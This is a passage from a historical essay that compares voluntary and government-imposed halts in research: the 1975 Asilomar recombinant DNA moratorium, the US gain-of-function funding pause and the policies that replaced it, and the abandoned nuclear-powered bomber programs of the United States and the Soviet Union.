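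Biologists did not always keep voluntary promises. In the early 1970s the NIH began asking outside researchers to sign a memorandum of understanding before they received certain hybrid viruses, and according to Fredrickson, a number of them broke it. The moratorium had advantages over that arrangement because it was public and brief, and the best-known people in the field had endorsed it. Compliance was probably high, but the record is too thin to prove it was complete.

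### The decision at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They had very little data on the risks, and the experiments covered by the moratorium were the most direct way to get more. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the strict categories one working group had proposed. Singer then asked what had changed in the past six months.

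Brenner helped break the deadlock by championing biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. Until then the discussion had been mostly about physical containment, meaning equipment and procedures that keep microbes inside. With both, scientists could do riskier experiments without relying entirely on careful technique.

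On the third evening, several lawyers explained who might be liable if someone got hurt. The organizers stayed up that night writing a statement, and in the morning Brenner pressed for a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. The vote on the full statement came as the lunch bell rang, and Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The near-unanimity was partly due to haste. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who thought most participants knew too little about dangerous microbes, later said he had voted in favor because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

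The final version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk:

| Risk | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally |
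| Low | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria and plasmids | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work that could make microbes more dangerous |
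| Too great for existing containment | Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes; cloning toxin genes; large-scale work with potentially harmful products |

Most of the work that the Berg letter had put off could therefore resume. Tumor-virus experiments like the one that had worried Pollack fell mainly into the moderate category, provided the bacteria could not thrive outside the laboratory. The toxin experiments stayed on hold. The organizers expected to tighten or loosen the categories as they learned more.

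### The NIH guidelines

The day after the conference, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, leaving almost no gap between the voluntary pause and official regulation. Permanent guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from standard practice (P1) to the air locks and showers used for the most dangerous known microbes (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm the safety of such strains by feeding them to animals.

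The guidelines were not a statute, but the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. It had no such power over private companies, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that companies without NIH funding have followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Regulators did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. By then, a 1977 conference had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that a cell must edit out. Bacteria cannot do this, so they were unlikely to make working proteins from most natural animal genes. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that some were part of the curriculum in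 good high schools.

### What kept the halt in place

The moratorium held worldwide for its intended term, as far as the evidence goes, and ended through the process its organizers had laid out. Resuming the work early would have cost little, since the equipment was cheap and the staff had stayed in their laboratories. Scientists also had reasons to resume, because no other technique did the job as well and an early start might have won them an important scientific race. Since cost cannot explain why the halt held, the remaining explanation is authority, in this case the profession's ability to restrain its own members.

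It is less clear whether this halt was tested. Just before the pause, scientists with the means to do the forbidden experiments had wanted to do them, which is not true of many halts. Many scientists also protested when the letter appeared, according to the National Library of Medicine, and Anderson complained in the journal *Nature* that it was pompous, but these were objections to the pause rather than attempts to break it. Watson did try to end the moratorium, but he did so at the meeting the signers had called to decide whether it should end. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the scientists' solidarity as unmatched in the fifty years since, although influenza researchers also agreed to a voluntary moratorium in 2012.

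### Watson's regret and the cost of caution

Watson soon thought himself a "jackass" for signing, and later called the moratorium a silly emotional response. He was right that the danger had been overstated. Scientists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall agree that the fears were greatly overstated, but still call the episode a remarkable success.

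These judgments are compatible, because the signers had to decide before anyone knew the answer. Watson's side did have some evidence, since Anderson and another British scientist reported at Asilomar that the standard laboratory strain was a poor carrier of plasmids to other gut bacteria. But that finding addressed only part of the danger, and learning more was worth a delay of only seven months.

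The guidelines that followed were a greater burden than the moratorium itself. Researchers who wanted to clone mammalian genes had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories, and one American group had to take its work to Britain. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-risk facility in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete as the rules loosened. A fair estimate of the halt's burden should include these later years, since the scientists had accepted the rules as the condition for resuming work.

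### What the organizers left off the agenda

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses of the technique. Berg and Singer explained that the choice was deliberate, because time was short and such applications seemed remote. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

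Historians have reasonably criticized Asilomar for its narrow agenda, since a meeting of molecular biologists could not speak for everyone their work might affect. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, told the participants that weighing risks against benefits was a decision for society. But the narrow agenda was probably one reason they reached agreement in four days. Even Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a critical history, conceded that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. Biological weapons also had a separate forum in the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning their development and stockpiling. It took effect a month after the conference, though it had no system for checking compliance. The ethical questions had no comparable forum, and scientists soon had to answer them in public.

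In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci had suggested in the press that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The council imposed a three-month local moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. After more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended rules much like the NIH guidelines, and the city made them law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none passed.

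Berg, who spent much of this period testifying and traveling, told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The signers had persuaded their own colleagues, but their standing gave them much less influence with city councillors and members of Congress. Still, the Cambridge board's conclusion suggests that at least some outsiders would have accepted the scientists' precautions given enough time.

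### The patent and the arrival of commerce

In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Niels Reimers, who ran the university's licensing office, had suggested it after reading about the frog experiment in *The New York Times* that May. Stanford applied when it did because the filing deadline was close. The application did not break the moratorium, because it involved no forbidden experiment, but it looked bad for a university whose scientists were urging everyone else to hold back. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants at Asilomar did not know about the application. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims to the invention.

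Cohen told colleagues that the university, not he, would profit, and later argued that Stanford could use its licenses to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that the technology was effectively controlled during the commercial race that followed. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, 14 months after Asilomar. Several groups were soon competing to clone the gene for human insulin, and the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with the natural gene. Genentech had chemists build an artificial version instead, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and its scientists produced insulin in bacteria in 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar another group might have produced insulin first.

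## Conditional funding and the US gain-of-function pause

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government withheld new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Like the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar, the pause made no experiment illegal and could bind only scientists who wanted federal money. Officials could grant exemptions, and they had to decide case by case which experiments the pause covered. Much of the argument about whether the pause worked concerns those decisions.

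### The ferret experiments and the accidents of 2014

In its FAQ on the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) defined gain-of-function research as any modification that gives a biological agent a new or enhanced activity, a definition broad enough to include engineering bacteria to make insulin. The controversy was about a much smaller group of experiments, in which scientists alter a virus to learn which mutations would help it spread or cause worse disease. Supporters hope this knowledge will help health authorities recognize a dangerous natural strain early and prepare vaccines. Critics object that the experiments may themselves create a dangerous strain, which could then escape from the laboratory.

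In 2011 two groups of scientists disclosed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison led one group, and the other was Dutch. Some biosecurity experts estimated that an escaped virus could kill up to 40 million people, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017). Others worried that publishing the methods would help someone make a weapon.

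H5N1 researchers responded in early 2012 with a voluntary moratorium on their own work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they ended it in January 2013, a month before the government released new policies for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. The moratorium allowed time for discussion, but the scientists with the most interest in resuming the work also decided when to resume it.

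The government's pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. One at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention affected up to 75 scientists (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The accidents were unrelated to the ferret studies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) notes, but they weakened the assurance that careful laboratories could contain whatever they made, because federal laboratories were supposed to be among the careful ones.

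### What the October 2014 order covered

The White House announced the pause on October 17, 2014. The order by the U.S. Government (2014) applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. Officials chose these viruses because they can spread through the air and might therefore cause a pandemic. The order's effect on a laboratory depended on who was paying and how:

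- New federal funding: agencies released none for covered experiments.
- Existing federal contracts: agencies stopped the covered work.
- Existing federal grants: agencies asked scientists to pause voluntarily.
- Work without federal money: the government encouraged scientists to join the pause but could not require it.

The request that grant holders pause their work was stronger than it sounds, because NIH said in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that it would also withhold continuation funding, which keeps a multi-year grant going. A scientist who declined to pause could therefore run out of money.

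The order allowed much related work to continue. Scientists could study natural strains, provided they did not expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. They could also run computer models or work with isolated viral genes that could not produce an infectious virus. Kawaoka's group used isolated genes to identify mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells. When the pause ended, Kawaoka said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that the group would propose testing those mutations in viruses. The pause had delayed the riskiest step, but the team and its research program remained in place to take it. The NIH also kept accepting applications for covered experiments and told reviewers not to mark them down, so new projects could be ready when funding resumed.

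The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by determining in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. This left the decision to the same agency that had already chosen to fund the research.

The pause was to end once the government adopted a policy on funding such experiments. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish within a year. The advice alone took about 20 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and completed its recommendations in June 2016. The White House issued guidance to agencies in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, adopted its own framework that December. The pause had lasted three years and two months. It continued past the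 target because the order tied its end to the new policy rather than to a date, but scientists who had planned for a one-year delay had to wait more than three years.

### How many projects stopped

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge, warning that the number could change. Later counts differ: the Congressional Research Service reported that the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which received exemptions, while NIH director Francis Collins, according to Newser, told *The New York Times* that it had affected 21 projects, of which ten, all on influenza or MERS, received exceptions. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives no totals that would resolve the difference.

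The two counts may differ because officials added projects after the first review. Both leave 11 projects without an exemption. The government exempted 39 percent of the projects it had stopped by one count and 48 percent by the other. Some exemptions may have been justified, since MERS was killing people at the time and researchers needed ways to study it. But exempting so many projects made the halt considerably weaker than its announcement suggested.

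Collins thought the 11 remaining studies were "probably obsolete" by the end of 2017 and expected scientists who still wanted to do them to reapply. At least two of the paused projects later received approval. The temporary halt may have effectively cancelled some of the others, because the scientific question had changed.

### The Wuhan coronavirus experiments

A project can also continue without an exemption if officials decide that it falls outside the definition of the halted research, as the NIH did in 2016 with experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The NIH funded the work through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the decision using internal emails that the group, a critic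 of the research, obtained through a lawsuit.

In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had already built two chimeras, viruses made from parts of different viruses. They had put genes from newly discovered bat viruses into another bat virus, WIV1, which is related to SARS. EcoHealth wanted to test whether the chimeras could infect animal cells and mice carrying human genes. It also proposed building chimeras based on the MERS virus.

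NIH staff asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's director, replied on June 8 that it did not, because the new viruses were SARS-like, not SARS itself. He wrote that nobody had shown that WIV1 infected people or made them ill, and that a 2015 study led by Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina had found that SARS became less infectious when it carried the gene for WIV1's spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells. He added that the proposed MERS chimeras were very unlikely to cause disease because they were so distant from the deadly strain.

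A grant officer sent these assurances to more than a dozen colleagues and asked for concerns. Linda Lambert, who headed a respiratory diseases branch, agreed that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause." She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak had promised adequate stopping points. Several others replied that they had no concerns. One of them asked the next day whether any of the money was going to China, and learned that most of it was. On July 7 the NIH told EcoHealth that it could proceed, provided that it stopped and notified the agency if a chimera grew ten times better than expected. Daszak replied that they were happy to hear that "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted."

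But Daszak's letter did not mention that a more recent study it cited, by Baric's team, had concluded that viruses in the WIV1 group could infect people directly and might spread to a limited extent. One of the chimeras also carried a spike gene from a virus called SHC014, which Daszak had described to *Nature* as a "clear and present danger" after Baric's earlier work on it. EcoHealth later reported that one chimera was far more infectious than WIV1 in mice with human genes, and that at some points in the experiment its growth had exceeded the NIH's limit.

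The NIH maintains that neither the pause nor the policy that followed it covered the project. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the grant, told Congress that the experiments were not the kind of gain-of-function research the pause covered. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor and longtime critic of such work, calls the approval a clear violation and argues that the order's reference to "SARS viruses" plainly included the viruses in this project.

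The mouse results do not settle this dispute, because the order's standard was what scientists could reasonably anticipate before the experiment. The order's wording arguably allowed the NIH's reading, and the 2015 study gave that reading some scientific support. The agency's process is harder to defend. Officials relied heavily on assurances from the organization whose funding was at stake, and no one asked whether the pause covered the chimeras until they already existed. The only later check also depended on EcoHealth to notice excessive growth and report it promptly. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because it concluded that EcoHealth had failed to do so, and in 2025 barred the organization and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

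The chimeras in these experiments were too genetically different from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have been its source. Nobody has proved whether the pandemic began with a laboratory escape or natural spread from animals. Either way, the 2016 decision is evidence of how the NIH applied the pause.

### Work without American money

The US government had leverage over the Wuhan experiments because it was funding them. It had no such leverage over a company, foundation or foreign government that used its own money. When the pause began, Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* gave the Dutch H5N1 work as an example of research funded and carried out abroad. That example needs correcting, because the Congressional Research Service describes the ferret studies as NIH-funded. The pause would have affected a Dutch laboratory that relied on NIH money, but the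 laboratory could in principle have looked for another sponsor. A grant agency had even less influence over secret state programs, such as the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons.

### The P3CO review

On December 19, 2017, the NIH lifted the pause and HHS began using a review framework known as P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. The framework extended beyond the three kinds of virus in the 2014 order to any pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful, but only if the result was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. A project needed review if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would create, transfer or use such a pathogen.

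A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If NIH staff then considered funding it and judged that it met the definition, they referred it to a panel at HHS. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could work safely and respond to accidents, and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The panel then advised the NIH, which made the final decision.

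The panel reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record kept by an HHS preparedness office:

| Referred | Project | Panel's decision on the enhanced-pathogen work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
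| 2019 | Work within a network of influenza research centers | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other parts |
| 2024 | Not public; mostly enhanced-pathogen work | Not acceptable as proposed | No funding |

The two projects from 2018 had first passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause began, the NIH redirected their money to other research within the same awards, so the scientists kept their grants. Five years later, the panel found no safer method that would work equally well.

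The panel reviewed only four proposals in more than six years, perhaps because very few scientists wanted to do such experiments, because the prospect of review put them off, or because NIH staff seldom thought a project met the definition. Data on proposals that scientists withdrew after referral would help to separate these explanations, but the Congressional Research Service found no public data of this kind. It also found that HHS appeared to be the only agency to have set up a review process under the 2017 guidance. The panel turned down two of the four proposals, but it could judge only the work that the NIH sent to it.

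### Disagreement over whether the pause worked

Scientists who did the research mostly describe the pause as a real constraint. Paul Duprex, then a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent a lot of time justifying it. Nobody could say whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field. Collins defended the resulting policy as rigorous and said it would let vital research go ahead safely.

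Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called the pause "really excellent news" when it began, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. He thought the framework that ended it was only a small step forward. If scientists ask whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, no safe experiment can answer with certainty, so a proposal could always meet the requirement that no safer alternative exist. Lipsitch doubted the answer was worth having, because every natural strain is different, and wanted the government to refuse such proposals altogether. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. He also objected to its exemption for surveillance work, because a dangerous strain made for surveillance is just as dangerous as one made for any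 other purpose.

These critics wanted lasting control over the experiments, whereas the 2014 order imposed only a pause until the government had a policy. Judged by the order's terms, the halt held for 11 projects within the federal funding system. The halt was also tested, because scientists able to do the work sought ways to continue, and several did so through exemptions. On Ebright's reading, the Wuhan experiments also count as failures of the halt. Even on the NIH's reading, the pause did not cover some work that many people would have expected it to stop.

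### The 2025 order and the policy now in force

The pandemic revived demands for tighter rules. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would send more experiments to special review, partly because of concern about the Wuhan work, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch and several co-authors supported the policy, calling the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security", the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

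President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. An NIH notice implementing the order, quoted by the University of Maine, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible. The NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. The Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about twice as many as in 2014. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so some scientists thought the suspension covered the wrong research.

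The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both P3CO and the 2024 policy. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The prohibition has no planned end, so it amounts to a cancellation of federal support, although the government must review the policy at least every four years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the prohibition the first explicit ban of its kind.

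Several provisions address weaknesses of the earlier pause. Scientists must state in writing whether their work might meet the definition. An independent panel will review the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work that others pay for, so the government will learn about some private research that its ban doesn't cover. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organizations would require a new law.

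The dispute over definitions has continued. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Broader wording makes it harder to argue that a risky virus is exempt, but it also means officials have to review more harmless research.

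Like the 2014 pause, the 2025 suspension has outlasted the government's timetable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end once agencies had published their guidance and set up the review panel. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026. Late that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed no such guidance from NIH and described the flagged projects as paused.

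## Rivalry, substitutes and the nuclear-powered aircraft

The American pause on virus research could not bind foreign laboratories that took no American money. This problem is more serious with weapons, because a country that stops work may leave an enemy with a weapon it cannot match. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, which both tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber in the 1950s, gave up without a treaty or inspection of each other's work. Neither country flew an aircraft on nuclear power. President Kennedy ended the American program in March 1961. The Soviet government never announced that it had stopped, and accounts of when it stopped differ by several years.

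### Why both countries wanted one

An ordinary bomber can stay up only as long as its fuel lasts, whereas one with a reactor might fly for days or weeks. It could reach distant targets from bases at home, and a surprise attack could not catch it on the ground. On Labor Day 1952, the US Air Force was reminded how vulnerable parked bombers were when tornadoes at a Texas base destroyed or disabled two-thirds of its B-36 heavy bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025). MiGFlug's *The Tu-95LAL* explains that range was the main problem for Soviet planners too.

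American work began in 1946 under an Air Force contract. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear research, had a group of experts at MIT assess the idea. They predicted that the project would take fifteen years and cost at least a billion dollars, and warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then. They were right about the missiles and their cost estimate was close, but they were, if anything, too optimistic about how soon the aircraft could be built.

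Their report did not settle the argument, because each side quoted the part that supported its view. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024) says the Air Force cited the "strong probability" that some form of nuclear flight was achievable, while scientists and budget officials cited the warning that a crash site would be uninhabitable. The aircraft manufacturers and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy backed the Air Force. The Bureau of the Budget sided with the scientists, as did Eisenhower's secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, who thought "it still would have been a bum airplane" even if everything had gone perfectly.

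### The weight of the shielding

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and pushes it out of the back at high speed. In a nuclear jet, a reactor supplies the heat instead. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which air flows through the reactor and picks up heat from the fuel elements. This was the simpler design, but its exhaust was radioactive. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which then heats the air in the engine. This kept the air out of the reactor but required unproven pumps, heat exchangers and materials.

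A running reactor emits neutrons and gamma rays, and shielding a crew from them takes a lot of heavy material. A submarine can carry the weight, and the Navy's *Nautilus* was at sea under nuclear power by 1955. In an aircraft, extra shielding requires more thrust, so the reactor has to produce more heat and therefore more radiation to block. In General Electric's first ground tests, the reactor gave off more gamma radiation than its designers had expected.

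Designers tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. But this left the rest of the aircraft exposed to radiation, so engineers had to find out how well tires, oils, insulation and electronics would withstand it. Mechanics could not approach the aircraft unprotected after it landed, and General Electric planned to remove the reactor with a shielded vehicle. Some supporters suggested using older airmen, who would need less shielding because they would probably die of other causes before the radiation killed them.

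Neither cycle solved the problem. In November 1959 the AEC judged that the direct cycle was ahead in engineering but needed a large reactor, and therefore a large, heavy shield. The indirect cycle was expected to need a smaller reactor and a lighter shield, but nobody had used its coolant in a reactor, and Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

### Reactors as passengers

Between 1955 and March 1957 the Air Force made 47 flights with a small reactor in the bomb bay of a converted B-36, the NB-36H. The flights tested the shielding and the effect of radiation on the aircraft's equipment. The reactor did not power the engines or anything else on board. The reactor weighed 35,000 pounds, and the cockpit section, lined with lead and rubber, added nearly 12 tons. According to Smithsonian magazine, the aircraft flew for 215 hours and the reactor ran for 89 of them. A second plane followed to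 measure radiation, and a third carried parachutists ready to seal off a crash site.

The tests showed that a crew could fly with a working reactor, but this was much easier than building a nuclear-powered bomber. Smithsonian magazine gives the reactor's power as one megawatt, and other accounts give three. General Electric designed a later ground-test reactor to produce up to 35 megawatts, enough for two jet engines, but the proposed bomber was to have four.

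The engineers got further on the ground. At the end of 1955 General Electric ran a jet engine on nuclear heat alone at the AEC's testing station in Idaho, though the whole assembly weighed eighty tons and travelled on rails. Five years later a reactor started two engines without any chemical fuel. The company finished an $8 million hangar for the bomber in July 1959, but it never housed an aircraft. The AEC had decided the previous December that nuclear test flights could not start from any of its sites, because of the risk of a crash.

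The Soviet equivalent of the NB-36H was the Tu-95LAL, a converted Tu-95 bomber that Soviet engineers called the Swallow. It flew in 1961 with a reactor that likewise provided no thrust. MiGFlug counts 34 flights between May and August. The flights showed that the aircraft could carry a reactor, but that shielding its interior would be too difficult.

### How fear of the other side kept the work going

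Garthoff (2016), who had worked on Soviet affairs at the CIA, traced the rivalry through declassified American intelligence estimates and a Russian account published after the Cold War. Soviet scientists had studied a nuclear bomber since 1952, and engineers had built a full-scale mockup, but the government did not make the bomber a priority until 1955. That December, Soviet intelligence learned of an NB-36H flight and concluded that the Americans had successfully tested their shielding and taken a step toward a bomber. The Soviet program sped up the following year. The Soviet analysts were right about what the Americans were testing, but they overestimated what the flight had achieved. The General Accounting Office (GAO) later recorded that the first airborne experiments with the reactor did not begin until February 1956.

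American fears grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee cited the launch that month when it urged Eisenhower to speed up the nuclear aircraft. In November the intelligence agencies mentioned a Soviet nuclear aircraft in their annual estimate for the first time. They had no positive evidence of a program but thought one probably existed.

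Air Force intelligence went much further in June 1958, adding a dissenting footnote that said it believed the Soviets might already be testing a nuclear propulsion system in flight. Garthoff counts Air Force dissents in eight of eleven estimates, all predicting faster Soviet progress than the other agencies did. The Soviet Union did not fly a reactor until 1961, and even then the reactor did not power the aircraft. The Air Force was right that a program existed but badly wrong about how far it had got, and it had an interest in the answer because it needed a Soviet competitor to justify its own program.

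On December 1, 1958, the trade journal *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. It printed dimensions and artist's sketches, and its editor blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching. The story was false. The aircraft was a conventional jet bomber, which the Americans had code-named Bounder, and it did not fly until October 1959. Some of the article's details matched secret intelligence reports, so historians suspect that somebody leaked them to build support for the American program, but nobody ever publicly identified the source.

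Eisenhower told reporters nine days later that there was "absolutely no intelligence" behind the report. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, testified the next summer that any date for a Soviet nuclear flight was pure conjecture. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* recounts that by then the imaginary bomber was on sale as a plastic model kit. The editor who published the report eventually argued that it mattered little whether the aircraft had flown, because the United States was falling behind anyway.

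In November 1959 Vasily Yemelyanov, the head of the Soviet civilian nuclear agency, visited Idaho and denied that his country had flown a nuclear aircraft, saying it would have told everyone if it had. Garthoff, who was interpreting for the delegation, privately asked him about the program. Yemelyanov replied that there was one, because "it would be foolish not to" have one. Supporters of the American program reasoned in much the same way.

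Neither side could see how badly the other was doing. Garthoff also found that American estimates of the Soviet program tracked doubts about the American program more closely than news from the Soviet Union. This is a good reason to be wary of using a rival's supposed progress to justify continuing a project, whether the rival is the Soviet Union in 1958 or China in AI today.

### Why the American program survived so long

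The false report was only one reason the program survived. Earlier in 1958 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense policy, had decided to cancel the aircraft, but the Air Force, the AEC and the Joint Committee blocked the decision. The alarm over Sputnik strengthened their case, but they still did not get a flight program. Eisenhower refused to approve early nuclear flights in February 1958 and agreed to sharp cutbacks in June 1959.

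The program had also survived without a Soviet scare. In April 1953 the National Security Council decided to eliminate it as unnecessary for national security, and the Pentagon removed the program's funding from the next budget. The Air Force kept the work going with money left over from earlier years, and by the end of 1954 the program had a more ambitious goal. Local interests also helped. After rumors of cuts reached Idaho in 1953, politicians there wanted one of their senators on the Joint Committee, and Henry Dworshak eventually got a seat.

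These repeated rescues kept the contractors at work but did not give them a stable goal. The GAO listed eight objectives in nine years:

| Period | Main objective |
|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | Demonstrate nuclear flight |
| May 1953 to November 1954 | Applied research and components |
| November 1954 to December 1956 | A bomber capable of supersonic dashes |
| January to March 1957 | Experimental work with no plan to fly |
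| April 1957 to February 1958 | Experimental work leading to flight |
| March to October 1958 | A militarily useful aircraft slower than sound |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | A missile-carrying bomber that could stay on airborne alert |
| July 1959 to March 1961 | Research on better reactors |

In February 1959 the Joint Committee itself complained that the government was spending $150 million a year on a "holding operation". It wanted a firm commitment to fly. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, drew the opposite conclusion that July. York wrote that most of the money had gone on attempts to fly early instead of on a good reactor, and that the United States was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly." (Smithsonian magazine attributes that verdict to the GAO, which was quoting York.)

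### Kennedy's cancellation and its cost

Eisenhower left the final decision to the next president, but the budget submitted in January 1961 cut the work by about half and supported only one of the two engine types, without specifying which. On March 28 Kennedy told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still "very remote" after nearly fifteen years, and that just reaching a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. He proposed to end work on the engines and the airframe.

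More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the program at the time. Kennedy kept some research on reactors and heat-resistant materials under the AEC, which had nearly $20 million for it the following fiscal year, and some of the staff and equipment moved to the new work. This reduced the harm from the cancellation, much as termination payments later did for the makers of the supersonic airliner. Research on nuclear rockets and a nuclear ramjet also continued.

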